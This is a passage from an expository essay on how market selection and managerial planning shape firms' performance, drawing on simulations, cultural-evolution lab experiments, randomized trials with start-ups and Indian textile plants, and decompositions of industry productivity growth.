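- **Sequential** firms spend both attempts on the first block until period 30, and then behave like parallel firms.

Off-line and baseline firms both draw changes at random, so off-line firms don't generate better ones. The only difference is that off-line firms discard bad changes before customers see them.

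In Levinthal and Posen's simulation, a firm's chance of surviving a period is its performance divided by that of the best firm, raised to a power that sets the strength of selection. If the best bakery scores 0.80, another scores 0.60, and the power is 0.1, the second bakery has a 2.8 per cent chance of closing in each period. If it tries a bad idea that lowers its score to 0.45, that chance doubles to 5.6 per cent until it drops the idea. Levinthal and Posen compared weak selection, which removed about half of the firms over 100 periods, with strong selection, which removed about 95 per cent.

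Without selection, all four strategies reached the same average performance of 0.69, so none was better in the long run. With selection they differed. Levinthal and Posen counted a survivor as an error if it would not have ranked among the best firms had every firm lived to period 100. If ten firms survived, for example, the right ones were the ten that would have come top. Strong selection gave these results:

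| Strategy | Share of survivors that were errors | Gain in average performance from selection, compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71% | – |
| Integrated | 65% | 9.3% larger |
| Parallel | 66% | 3.9% larger |
| Sequential | 77% | 6.7% smaller |

Levinthal and Posen explain the differences by "selectability", meaning how well a firm's current performance predicts its long-run performance. They measured it as the correlation between performance in a given period and performance in period 100. In period 15, the correlation was 0.52 for integrated firms, 0.36 for baseline firms and 0.27 for sequential firms. They also describe these figures as shares of variance explained, but those shares are the squares of the correlations, about 27, 13 and 7 per cent, so early performance left most of the later variation unexplained even among integrated firms.

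Baseline firms are hard to judge because a good firm may be in the middle of a failed trial. Sequential firms make fast, steady progress early on, and at first selection seems to work extremely well on them. But when they start on the second block in period 30, the new choices change the value of the old ones, and much of what made a firm look good no longer applies. A technology company that perfects its product before it thinks about selling it could mislead investors in the same way.

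When survival depended on results over the last 20 periods instead of only the current one, selection errors fell slightly among baseline firms, because their bad periods averaged out, but rose among the other three kinds. An integrated firm's performance only improves, so its past results understate how well it is doing now. A single round of selection at period 15, similar to a venture capital decision, produced more errors than continuous selection for every strategy.

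In these simulations, planning made selection more accurate. When integrated and baseline firms competed in equal numbers under strong selection, integrated firms made up 63 per cent of the survivors, and the best firm was an integrated one nearly 80 per cent of the time. This is compatible with the hiding effect, because that effect concerns how learning hides what an individual inherited, while Levinthal and Posen asked whether selection finds the firms that will perform best after they have learned. Off-line evaluation can make a firm's future performance easier to predict while making its original recipe harder to infer.

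The advantage was statistically clear but small. Surviving integrated firms ended 0.0047 ahead of surviving baseline firms, less than 1 per cent of the average performance. Error rates also need to be compared with chance. If ten of 200 firms survived by chance, about 95 per cent of the survivors would be errors, so selection with an error rate of 71 per cent still sorted firms considerably better than chance. Relative to chance, strong selection also did better than weak selection. Levinthal and Posen conclude that weak selection makes fewer errors because its rate for baseline firms was about 40 per cent, but when half the firms survive, chance alone would produce a rate of about 49 per cent.

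Firms can also exploit the market's errors. Levinthal and Posen suggest that a firm with poor prospects may gain from a strategy that makes its results erratic, because this hides its weakness. A bakery on a bad street might survive longer by trying strange loaves. The experiments would be deliberate and serve the owner's interests, but they would make selection less likely to favor good bakeries.

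### Luck that lasts

Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, show that selection can favour the wrong firms even when no firm changes. In their basic model, half of the 50 firms are skilled, which adds 1 to their performance. Luck adds a random amount, which is fixed when a firm opens. For example, a bakery might open on a corner where the town later builds a railway station. In each period, the worst-performing tenth of firms close, and new firms, half of them skilled, replace them.

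When luck follows the normal bell curve, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. When luck has a "long tail", so that extreme good fortune is rare but not vanishingly rare, the share rises at first and then falls back towards a half. The reason is that the performance a firm needs to survive goes up as the worst firms leave. From the two distributions that Denrell and colleagues used, one can calculate how many of the firms above a given level are skilled, if half of all firms are skilled to begin with:

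| Performance needed to survive | Skilled share with normal luck | Skilled share with long-tailed luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 67% |
| 2 | 87% | 63% |
| 3 | 94% | 59% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 53% |

If luck is normally distributed, hardly any firm scores 10, and a firm that does almost certainly needed skill as well as luck. But if the distribution of luck has a long tail, a firm that scores 10 must have been extremely lucky, and one extra point for skill made little difference.

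The decline occurs only if firms' luck persists. If firms draw new luck in every period, each period tests their skill again, and the skilled share keeps rising with either distribution. The decline also requires that firms compete against one another, since it disappears if every firm above a fixed level survives. Denrell and colleagues found the same rise and fall without closures, when better-performing firms grew by 10 per cent per period and the others shrank by 10 per cent, which resembles selection in Nelson and Winter's industry. It also occurred when new firms had a 90 per cent chance of copying a survivor's level of skill, but not when they always copied.

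Average performance keeps rising throughout, so customers may not be worse off. But people who study the oldest firms to learn what made them successful lose out, because they can copy a firm's skill but not an advantage such as its location near a railway station. If the skill is planning, long survival is even weaker evidence of foresight than Alchian's coin-tossing example suggests. Under these conditions, the best planners may be more common among middle-aged firms than among the oldest.

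### Selection inside the firm

Managers can also run their own selection process, as in Levinthal and Marino's model of written templates and the practices that staff develop from them. The following averages come from simulated organisations with strong internal selection and occasional random changes to the templates, where staff evaluated half of their changes before making them.

| Environment | Dependence between elements | Rigid practices | Adaptable practices | Templates behind the adaptable practices |
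|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Low | 0.687 | 0.629 | 0.682 |
| Stable | High | 0.654 | 0.576 | 0.613 |
| Changing | Low | 0.563 | 0.546 | 0.541 |
| Changing | High | 0.569 | 0.534 | 0.546 |

Rigid practices did better in all four cases, but for different reasons. In the first row, the templates of the adaptable organisations were almost as good as those of the rigid ones, so nearly all of the loss came from harmful changes by staff. In the third row, the staff's changes helped slightly, and the loss came from poor templates that adaptation had protected. When internal selection was only moderate, adaptable practices did better in a changing environment, by 0.524 to 0.516 where dependence was low.

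The organisation in this model copies whatever performs best at the moment. *Mendel in the C-Suite* (Levinthal, 2017) describes a manager who selects more deliberately. Gregor Mendel could not dictate the features of each pea plant, but he chose which plants to cross and compared the results. Likewise, a "Mendelian" executive who doesn't know the best strategy in advance starts several experiments close to what the firm can already do, rather than waiting for random accidents. The executive decides what will count as success, then expands some projects and ends others.

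This position lies between blind search and design because managers use foresight to choose both the experiments and the criteria for judging them. Market selection acts on a firm's total profit, while managers can reward a single project long before it earns anything. Levinthal compares this with Arthur Samuel's early program for playing draughts. The result of a game revealed little about which moves had been good, so Samuel also rewarded moves that led to promising positions. Managers can likewise use milestones to reward progress on a new product. Levinthal admits that this separation from the market leaves managers as much room for stubbornness and foolishness as for foresight.

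Varied experiments achieve little if one person judges them all by the same standard. *Selection* (2024), a chapter of Levinthal's book on organisational adaptation, gives the example of computer disk drives. Makers of desktop computers had no interest in smaller, lighter drives, while makers of the new laptops were enthusiastic. A drive manufacturer that asked only its existing desktop customers would have ended a good project. Levinthal therefore recommends giving people with different views some control over resources. A firm can also revise its criteria, and he treats Intel's exit from memory chips as partly a change of this kind.

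Deciding when to stop a project is harder. According to *Selection*, the typical early project is a partial failure, with some deadlines missed and some customers mildly interested. No result can prove that a different version or market would not succeed. A manager can set strict limits in advance, but these would also rule out useful, unexpected discoveries.

The Mendelian executive is an image of management that Levinthal's article doesn't test. Almost any real manager falls between perfect design and blind chance, so the image needs more precise claims before evidence could count against it. *Mendelian explorations* (Marengo, Settepanella and Valente, 2023) takes a step in this direction with a simple model in which firms can search only near their current position. In the model, this restriction alters the usual predictions about when to explore and when to exploit existing knowledge.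 Another test concerns selectability. If a project's milestones correlate only weakly with its eventual profit, a Mendelian executive will end good projects for the same reason that markets close good firms.

### How far the results depend on the assumptions

The modeller chooses the landscape, how much firms can foresee, and how selection works. Each of these choices can reverse a result. The bakery's map was useful because the best loaf happened to be in the column with the better average. If the best loaf had been a short-rise loaf and the other short-rise loaves had been terrible, the same map would have led the baker away from it. Random landscapes contain both cases, and nobody knows how closely real firms' choices resemble random ones.

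Levinthal and Posen's off-line firms foresee the effect of one change at a time, perfectly and at no cost, whereas real prototypes cost money and sometimes give misleading results. *Selection* places most evaluation between the two extremes, as when a manufacturer tries a new process in one plant while the others keep the old one. In Levinthal and Marino's model, the value of flexibility depended on how often staff checked their changes, so a result that assumes flawless checking can't be applied to firms that often guess wrong.

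Most landscape models also assume that trying something once reveals its true value. *Cautious Exploitation* instead models options as slot machines with different average payouts, so a good choice sometimes turns out badly, just as a sound way of developing products may still produce a failure. In a landscape without noise, a firm typically errs by settling for a merely good option. When results are noisy, it can also abandon an excellent one after a bad month. Firms in this model did best in a wide range of settings when they changed their beliefs slowly and mostly stuck with the option they believed to be best. Deliberate exploration mattered more when the main difficulty was discovering a good option.

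The selection rule can also matter, since the decline in skill that Denrell and colleagues found depends on relative competition. Levinthal and Posen, however, got similar results whether survival depended on a firm's rank or on its performance relative to the leader, which makes their conclusions more credible. But they left out new entrants and changing environments.

These simulations can refute general claims, such as that planning always weakens selection or that tougher selection always leaves better firms. They can't show how common the exceptions are, but they identify what to measure: how well early results predict later ones, how often planned changes succeed, and how long good luck lasts. For example, a researcher could compare bakeries that test new loaves in a trial kitchen with bakeries that test them on customers. If Levinthal and Posen's explanation applies to bakeries, this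 year's sales should predict later sales better at the bakeries with trial kitchens.

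## Controlled experiments with people and firms

People in an experiment bring their own foresight, whereas a modeller decides how much foresight simulated firms have. The researcher controls what participants can learn from one another. Many laboratory studies of this kind test whether a tool can improve without its makers understanding it. Outside the laboratory, economists have given training or advice to randomly chosen founders and managers and then followed their firms.

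### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi reported an experiment in which students in Lille tried to make a wheel roll faster down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions. The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student made five attempts, and the next student saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels and their successor's were fast.

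A wheel spins up more easily if its weights are close to the hub. It also gets a better start if it is unbalanced, with more weight towards the top and right. The best wheel is a compromise, because moving a weight outwards to unbalance the wheel also makes it harder to spin. To test whether students understood this, the researchers showed each of them ten pairs of wheels and asked which would be faster, or whether there would be no difference.

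Average wheel speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour for the first student in a chain to 145.7 for the fifth, closing about 70 per cent of the gap to the fastest possible wheel. The average test score barely changed, from 4.60 out of 10 to 4.47. In another 14 chains, students could also write a short theory for their successor. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and only the last students in these chains understood the wheel slightly better.

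Most of the theories were incomplete or wrong. Of the 56 students who received one, 15 read something correct about keeping the weights close to the hub, 17 about unbalancing the wheel, 6 about both, and 18 about neither. Students who had read only about the hub mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than other students on test questions about the hub and worse on questions about balance. As in Gavetti and Levinthal's simulations, a crude picture of the problem narrowed the search, but here it brought no gain in speed.

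The four researchers concluded that a technology can improve without its users understanding it any better. But the students' changes were not blind, because they put the wheel's centre of mass in the middle or in the useful upper-right quarter far more often than they would have by chance. The researchers thought this had certainly sped up progress. A student can have a good sense of where to put a weight and still be unable to predict which of two drawn wheels would win.

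### Whether the test missed what people knew

François Osiurak and other researchers in Lyon suspected that the test was flawed. Their paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, points out that "no difference" was always a wrong answer. Students who expected the three answers to be right equally often would have chosen "no difference" about a third of the time.

This makes the scores hard to interpret. Guessing among all three answers gives an average score of 3.3 out of 10, guessing between the two wheels gives 5, and the students' scores lie in between. But a student who wrongly chose "no difference" for a third of the questions could still score up to 6.7, so a large gain in understanding should still have raised scores, though by less. The small number of chains is at least as serious a problem. The 95 per cent interval for the change in score ran from −0.34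 to 0.25 per generation, so the data were compatible with a gain of one whole question from the first student to the fifth.

The Lyon team rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests of 24 questions without the "no difference" option. This time understanding rose along with speed. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version in Gothenburg with 90 people in 18 chains, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They kept the ten pairs of wheels but removed the "no difference" option, and graded each person's written theory from 0 to 4. Test scores were unrelated to wheel speed. But the theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, and people who built faster wheels tended to write better theories. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test was flawed because people practised building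 wheels but were tested on comparing them.

Their own measure also has a weakness. Everyone after the first person in a chain had read a predecessor's theory, so some people may have written a good theory by repeating the one they had read. Speed and theories could also both improve along the chain without either causing the other.

Defenders of the Lille experiment reply that technology can improve without better understanding and that selective retention can produce much of the improvement, not that reasoning plays no part. The Lyon result is compatible with this, because people may learn how a wheel works by handling good ones. However, *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* describes a follow-up in which the Lyon team passed on only partial or degraded information, and performance still improved over the generations. Participants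 must have filled the gaps by reasoning or fresh trials, so faithful copying can't be the whole explanation.

To test whether understanding causes improvement, researchers would have to give some people a better understanding and keep everything else the same. The chains with written theories came closest to this, but only six students received a full theory, too few to show how much a good theory helps.

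### Passing on solutions or rules

Two experiments from 2026 varied what people pass on and what they find plausible. In *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Perez and Derex (2026) asked 400 people to assign eight guests to eight rooms. The guests had hidden preferences about rooms and neighbours, and each participant had ten attempts. Some participants received a complete arrangement from the previous generation, while others received one rule of thumb, for example that two particular guests must be neighbours.

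People who received an arrangement tried 7.8 different arrangements on average, compared with about 9.1 for those who received a rule or worked without help. Inheriting either one raised scores, and by the last attempt the two groups' scores did not reliably differ. Over three generations, the share of people who wrote a correct rule rose in the chains that passed on rules but not in those that passed on arrangements. Perez and Derex suggest that passing on arrangements led to improvement mainly through blind variation and retention, while passing on rules improved people's understanding of the problem.

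That is a reasonable guess, but it comes from an analysis they had not planned in advance. Like the wheel test, it also doesn't rule out that people who can't state a correct rule may still choose their next arrangement better than chance. The form of teaching also depended on the setting in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (Roberts-Gaal, Bolic and Cushman, 2025), where groups more often taught procedures when conditions were stable, and goals and causes when conditions varied.

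Having a theory can also lead people away from good solutions. Saral, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions*, had 480 people feed nine on-screen plants with blue, yellow or red nutrients. The best solution was one dose of blue, the cheapest nutrient, for each plant. Half of the participants saw grey plants and the other half saw coloured ones. The colours had no effect on the results, but many people matched the nutrients to them anyway, giving red to red plants and a mixture of red and blue to purple ones. Matching the colours cost about five times as much as the best solution.

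With grey plants, scores rose by about 17 points per generation, from a starting level of about 660. With coloured plants, scores did not improve by a statistically significant amount. The people with coloured plants were at least as good at choosing whom to learn from, picking the highest scorer of three 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the others. But they tried fewer different solutions, so there were fewer good ones to copy.

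Saral and colleagues changed what looked useful without changing what was useful, and participants produced variants based on what looked useful. They were clearly pursuing a goal, but the way they pursued it made good variants less likely. A baker who is sure that dark bread needs dark flour could similarly waste money for years, even with rivals nearby to learn from.

### Copying methods that few people discover

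If good ideas are rare, their survival depends on who copies whom. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues studied this in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations* (2022), with 3,450 people in 20 populations over 12 generations. Each person saw six images with a hidden order and had to sort them by comparing two at a time. If a pair was in the wrong order, the images swapped places. People earned more for using fewer comparisons.

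Two methods were much more common than the rest. In "selection sort", a person compares the first position with each of the others, then the second with each of those after it, and so on. This always takes 15 comparisons. In "gnome sort", a person takes the next image and compares it with its left-hand neighbour. If they swap, the person keeps moving the image left until it stops swapping, then goes back to where that sweep began. This takes five comparisons if the images are already in order, and about 11 on average if every starting order is equally likely. But gnome sort is harder to explain and learn, because each step depends on the result of the last one.

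The 150 people in the first generation worked alone. Of these, 26 used selection sort and 20 used gnome sort, or about two gnome sorters in each starting group of 15. Each starting group then gave rise to two populations, one where learners could see how well possible teachers had performed and choose among them, and one where they couldn't see this. By the last four generations, selection sort was the leading method in nine of the ten populations without this information, while gnome sort led in eight of the ten where learners could choose good performers.

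Because the paired populations began with the same inventors, the difference must come from the choice of teachers or from chance, and chance is unlikely to produce such a consistent pattern. As in Henrich and Boyd's model, a preference among teachers determined which variant spread, but here that variant was also at a disadvantage in transmission. Nearly two-thirds of those who learned from a high performer did not become high performers themselves. Gnome sort still spread because so many people chose to learn from those who used it.

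These scores give a rough comparison of what individual thought and copying contributed. On a scale where 1 is the theoretical maximum, people working alone averaged 0.33. In the last four generations, learners without performance information averaged 0.43, and learners who could choose whom to learn from averaged 0.51. Learning from others added about 0.10, and choosing whom to learn from added another 0.08. Planning deserves credit for more than the 0.33 that people achieved alone, because somebody had to work out every method that others copied, learners had a reward for improving on it, and they chose their teachers deliberately, by results.

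In a follow-up by Thompson and colleagues, some people worked alone for as many attempts as four generations. They did better than learners who had no information about teachers' performance, but worse than learners who could use that information to choose their teachers.

In a different task, people did better by practicing alone than by copying others. Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024), in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, had 570 students combine simple materials into tools and use the tools to build totem poles. Some students returned for four sessions of 25 minutes on different days. Others worked in chains of four, each inheriting the recipes the previous person had discovered. The returning students clearly outscored the chains. By the fourth session they needed about 3 minutes to rebuild what they already had, while the fourth person in a chain needed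 almost 9, which left less time for new discoveries. Groups of four working at the same time did no better than chains, partly because their members kept solving the same problems.

The sorting task gave learners a choice of teachers and a method they could use at once, while the totem task gave them one predecessor and a growing list of things to rebuild. Copying should therefore contribute most where good performers are easy to identify and their methods are easy to adopt. A bakery that keeps its staff resembles the returning students, since the people who found a recipe are still there to use it, while one with high staff turnover is closer to a chain of successive learners.

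### Teaching founders to test their theories

Experiments with real firms can show whether people can learn to plan better. *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision Making* reports the original trial in this line of research, which followed 116 Italian start-ups for about a year. All the founders attended ten training sessions on getting feedback from the market and judging whether their idea was feasible. A randomly chosen half also learned to work like scientists, by stating a theory of why customers would want the product, deriving predictions from it and testing them.

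Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2024), in *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making*, added three more trials, for a total of 759 firms. They describe a founder in London who sold consumer electronics and believed customers want a solution to their problem and find technical details confusing. To test this, he advertised some memory cards as solutions for particular devices and others as ordinary products. The cards advertised as solutions sold much better, and memory cards came to make up a third of the business. Founders in the comparison groups learned about the same tools, including surveys and experiments, but were free to use them as they liked. The trials therefore measure the value of theories and tests beyond that of ordinary market research.

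The table shows how much the training changed three outcomes. "Closures" are projects that the founders ended, and a "pivot" is a major change in what the firm offers or whom it serves.

| Trial | Firms | Closures (percentage points) | Pivots per firm | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milan, 2016 | 116 | +3.5 | +0.26 | +€10,799 |
| Milan, 2017 | 250 | +9.6 | +0.01 | +€1,517 |
| Turin, 2018 | 132 | +15.8 | −0.47 | +€3,254 |
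| London, 2019 | 261 | +9.7 | −0.04 | +€12,228 |
| All four | 759 | +9.8 | −0.05 | +€6,999 |

The effect of training on closures is the best established. About a third of all the founders ended their projects, and trained founders were more likely to do so and stopped almost three weeks earlier on average. Training also made founders 8.3 percentage points more likely to pivot exactly once and 3.7 points less likely to pivot more than twice. The first trial found that training led to more pivots, but the other trials did not.

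The revenue result is weaker. It is statistically significant when the four trials are combined, but Turin is the only individual trial where it is significant. Average revenue was about €16,000, but many firms earned nothing and one earned almost €1.5 million, so a few successful firms could strongly affect the estimate.

### Better ideas or better judgement

Camuffo and colleagues propose that training helps founders search more efficiently for good ideas and also makes them doubt the ideas they have. Suppose a baker will commit to a new loaf only if it seems to have at least an even chance of success. If the loaf falls short but another idea seems good enough, the baker pivots to that idea. If no idea does, the baker closes. More doubt should lead to more closures, while better search should prevent some closures by providing more alternatives. Closures rose, so Camuffo and colleagues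 infer that doubt had the stronger effect.

On this reading, the training mostly improved selection inside the firm. Founders evaluate an idea off-line when they reject it by reasoning, and on-line, at low cost, when they test it on a few customers. But a closure doesn't show that the idea was bad, because an overcautious founder would also close more often and sooner, and nobody can observe what the abandoned projects would have earned.

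The revenue figures provide a partial check because they include the firms that closed. Closing a firm doesn't increase its revenue, so if training had only caused more closures, average revenue across all the founders would have stayed the same or fallen. If the rise is real, some of the surviving businesses must have done better than they would have without the training. Their founders may have thought of better versions, or they may have thought of the same versions as everyone else and dropped the weak ones sooner. Gambardella, Camuffo and Spina argue in *Small Changes with Big Impact* that both happen, because founders spot better ideas and also predict an idea's value more precisely.

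Researchers could separate these explanations by recording every idea that founders consider, including those they reject, and asking independent judges to rate the ideas without knowing which founders had received the training. If trained founders' initial ideas were no better than those of untrained founders, the benefit would come from better judgement rather than directed variation.

The trials also tested only a small increase in planning. Interviewers rated how scientifically each founder made decisions on a scale from 0 to 5, and the training raised this rating by about 0.3. The modest effects on firms may therefore reflect how hard it is to change founders' habits more than how much planning can achieve.

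### Management advice in Indian textile plants

Founders in these trials changed their own plans, whereas in a trial that began in 2008, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues brought in consultants to change how established firms worked. The 17 firms, all near Mumbai, wove cotton fabric in large plants. The consultants spent a month assessing each plant in the trial. In the randomly chosen treatment plants, they then spent four more months helping managers adopt practices such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock.

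Productivity in the treatment plants rose by 17 per cent in the first year, and within three years the firms that had received the full advice had opened more plants than the others. This was a simple form of directed variation, because the consultants already knew that these practices, which were standard elsewhere, tended to work, and introduced them where they were missing.

Bloom and colleagues also asked why competition had not already removed the badly managed firms. They found that owners relied on family members to run their plants, so the better firms had too little managerial time to expand. Because selection was too weak to spread good practices, advice could improve firms a lot in a short time.

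When the researchers returned in 2017, the treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Firms most often said they dropped practices because a plant manager had left or directors had too little time. Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few to other firms in the study.

A deliberate improvement can thus last most of a decade and still depend on particular people. Some of these routines were lost when a manager left, although the firm is supposed to be the unit that keeps them. The pattern of spread also fits the sorting experiment, in which methods spread when learners could see who was doing well, because directors can compare their own plants but seldom see a rival's defect records.

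### From a trial to an industry

All these designs can show that what people know or learn changes what they try and keep, but they reveal much less about selection among competing firms. In the wheel experiment, every student except the last had exactly one successor, however fast or slow the wheel was, so the selection term for students in the Price equation is zero by design. Selection occurred only among each student's own attempts, when the student chose which arrangements to leave for the next person. Thompson and Saral and their colleagues let some people attract more learners than others, but their populations stayed the same size, the computer reported scores, and nobody went out of business after a bad attempt.

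Because each person gets only a few attempts, short chains also favour changes that help immediately. Since each laboratory task has a fixed best answer, such experiments can't show how long an advantage lasts once rivals respond to it.

In the trials with founders, trained and untrained firms worked in many different trades and mostly did not compete. The results estimate the effect of training a firm when most of its rivals are untrained. If a trained bakery takes its extra customers from the bakery next door, training every bakery in town would raise total sales by less than the trial suggests, and might not raise them at all.

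It is unclear from the trials which kind of firm selection would favour. More of the untrained founders kept their firms open, but the trained founders earned more revenue. The trials ran for at most 16 months, which is too short to tell which difference would matter more. A founder who closes one business may also take the habit of testing ideas into the next, so a study of whether that habit spreads would have to follow founders as well as firms.

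## Historical records of industries and technologies

Statistical offices record the output and employment of whole industries for decades, so economists can follow competing firms for much longer than they could in a trial with founders. The records also include firms that shrank or closed. These records rarely show why a firm changed what it did, though histories of particular companies and tools sometimes do.

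### Dividing up productivity growth

An industry's productivity can rise because existing firms improve, because better firms take business from worse ones, or because productive firms open and unproductive ones close. Economists separate these contributions with formulas closely related to the Price equation. *Aggregate Productivity Growth* (Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan, 2001) uses a five-part version that weights each factory by its share of the industry's output or working hours.

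- The within part is each continuing factory's starting share times the change in its productivity.
- The between part is the change in each continuing factory's share times the gap between its starting productivity and the industry's starting average.
- The cross part is the change in share times the change in productivity.
- The entry part is each new factory's final share times the gap between its productivity and the industry's starting average.
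- The exit part is each closed factory's starting share times the amount by which it fell short of that average.

The earlier example of two bakeries shows how much the choice of formula matters. The laggard went from 10 loaves an hour to 14 while its share of the work fell from 50 to 40 per cent, and the leader stayed at 20 loaves an hour. The town's average rose by 2.6 loaves an hour. Foster and her co-authors also use a second method, which replaces the starting values with the average of the starting and final values and so has no cross part.

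| Method | Within | Between | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price equation | 1.6 | 1.0 | – |
| Starting values | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Averages | 1.8 | 0.8 | – |

Depending on the method, improvement inside firms accounts for 62, 77 or 69 per cent of the same growth. The three methods differ only in how they treat the 0.4 loaves that the town lost because the lagging firm shrank as it improved.

### American factories and shops

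Between 1977 and 1987, output per hour in American manufacturing rose by about 21 per cent. Multifactor productivity, which compares output with labour, materials and capital together, rose by about 10 per cent. Foster and colleagues divided this growth as follows, with entry and exit combined:

| Productivity measure | Method | Within | Between | Cross | Entry and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
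| Multifactor | Starting values | 48% | −8% | 34% | 26% |
| Multifactor | Averages | 65% | 10% | – | 25% |
| Output per hour | Starting values | 77% | 8% | −14% | 29% |
| Output per hour | Averages | 70% | 0% | – | 30% |

The contribution of entry and exit barely changes from row to row, but the other contributions change a lot. Factories that became more productive tended to increase their output, while factories that cut their hours tended to raise their output per hour. The cross part is therefore positive when shares are measured by output and negative when they are measured by hours. Errors in the data have a similar effect, since a factory that overstates its hours looks both larger and less productive than it is.

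A negative cross part can be a sign of successful restructuring, as it was in the steel industry. The average steelworker worked at a plant with 7,000 employees in 1980 and 4,000 in 1985. Continuing plants cut jobs and re-equipped, and their output per hour rose. The within part was 93 per cent of the industry's growth in output per hour, and the cross part was −23 per cent. Small mills with a different technology were also replacing traditional steelworks, so planned change inside plants and competition between plants happened at the same time.

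Selection and learning also acted together among new factories. Many of the weakest closed, and the survivors improved faster than the industry as a whole. Of the factories that opened between 1972 and 1977, those that had closed by 1987 had started with output per hour about 17 per cent below that of established factories. The survivors had started about 6 per cent below, and by 1987 they had narrowed the gap to less than 2 per cent.

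Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan found in *Market Selection, Reallocation, and Restructuring in the U.S. Retail Trade Sector* that virtually all labour productivity growth in US retail in the 1990s came from new shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Many of the new shops belonged to national chains, and many of those that closed were independent.

Change in retail looks like nearly pure selection only if one counts shops. A chain that opens a hundred branches is copying a format that its managers designed and tested elsewhere. If a researcher counts firms instead, the same openings are the growth of an existing firm. Retail may therefore differ from manufacturing more in where the results of planning appear than in how much people plan. A manufacturer can introduce a better method in an old factory, while a retailer often needs a new building in a new place to do so.

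### Baselines and time spans

The contribution of entry and exit also depends on the time between the two measurements. According to Foster and colleagues, factories less than a year old account for about 1 per cent of manufacturing jobs, while those less than ten years old account for 26 per cent. If a factory opens in 1978 and improves every year until 1987, a ten-year comparison counts its whole advantage as entry, while yearly comparisons count most of the improvement as learning inside a continuing factory.

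Recessions also affect the results. Under the method based on starting values, improvement inside factories accounted for −9 per cent of multifactor productivity growth from 1977 to 1982, a period that ended in a deep slump, but 122 per cent of growth in output per hour. The method based on averages gave steadier figures for multifactor productivity, with improvement inside factories accounting for about half of the growth in weak periods and 80 per cent in the strong one. Machines stand idle in a slump, so a factory can seem less productive even if it has lost no know-how.

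Estimates of how much newcomers contribute to productivity growth also depend on which factories they are compared with. Foster and her co-authors compare them with the industry as it was at the start of the period. If productivity has risen across the industry since then, this method credits newcomers with progress that everybody has made. Melitz and Polanec, in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, compare entrants with surviving firms at the same date. They found that the older methods could misstate the contribution of entry and exit in Slovenian manufacturing by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth over five years.

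American factories that opened after 1977 produced 21 per cent of output in 1987, and their multifactor productivity was about 1 per cent lower than that of continuing factories. Those that closed had produced 22 per cent of output in 1977 and were about 4 per cent less productive than those that continued. On Melitz and Polanec's definition, entry and exit would have contributed roughly 0.7 points of the 10-point rise, or 7 per cent instead of 26. The lower figure is a better guide to what would have happened if the survivors had taken over the newcomers' business, provided they would have improved as much without the competition.

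Economists also disagree about what counts as a useful shift of resources. The usual formulas record a gain when workers move to firms with high average productivity. But a highly productive bakery may have full ovens, so another baker would add little. Nishida, Petrin and Polanec (2013), in *Exploring Reallocation's Apparent Weak Contribution to Growth*, instead measured whether workers moved to where an additional worker would produce more. They found clear gains from moving labour in Chile and Colombia, where the usual measure showed weak or negative ones. Cherniwchan and Najjar (2026), in *Sample Bias in Decompositions of Economic Dynamics*, add that applying these formulas to a sample of firms, as researchers commonly do, biases the results. Correcting for this changed the results for India's productivity growth.

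### Whether productive firms grow faster

In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) studied about 36,000 manufacturing firms in four countries from 2000 to 2007. They left out entry and exit because their data could not reliably identify them. In the median industry, shifts between continuing firms contributed 10 per cent of productivity growth in France, 9 per cent in the United States, 6 per cent in Britain and −1 per cent in Germany, and improvement inside firms provided the rest.

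The between part can be small because firms improved a great deal rather than because selection was weak, so Dosi and his co-authors also tested directly whether more productive firms grew faster. In a typical industry, being 1 per cent more productive this year went with about 0.2 percentage points more sales growth, but being 1 per cent more productive last year went with about 0.2 points less. A bakery that stayed 10 per cent more productive than its rivals in both years would grow no faster than they did, while one that had just gained a 10 per cent lead would grow about 2 points faster. In the earlier two-bakery calculation, by contrast, the leader grew faster than its rival for as long as it stayed more productive.

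Productivity explained only 14 to 19 per cent of the differences in growth, depending on the country, and nearly all of this came from recent changes in productivity rather than its level. Even these figures may be too high, because Dosi and his co-authors measure productivity by value added per worker, so a firm that wins a big contract will sell more and look more productive until it hires more people. Productivity could still have mattered most in determining which firms closed. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed newly founded American firms and found that the more productive ones survived more often, but that productivity explained little of which firms failed.

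More recent work suggests the link between firms' productivity and their employment growth has weakened. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020), in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity*, found that American businesses now adjust their employment less when their productivity changes. Biondi, Inferrera and colleagues (2025), in *Declining Job Reallocation in Europe*, found the same in many of 19 European countries, where the rate at which jobs move between continuing firms has fallen by an average of 21 per cent since about 2000. In German manufacturing, weaker responses to productivity explain about 40 per cent of the decline. Japan seems to have moved the other way. Fukao, Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Sources of Productivity Growth by Firm Size*, report that improvement inside large firms drove productivity growth through the 2000s, but shifts between firms have mattered more since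 the 2010s.

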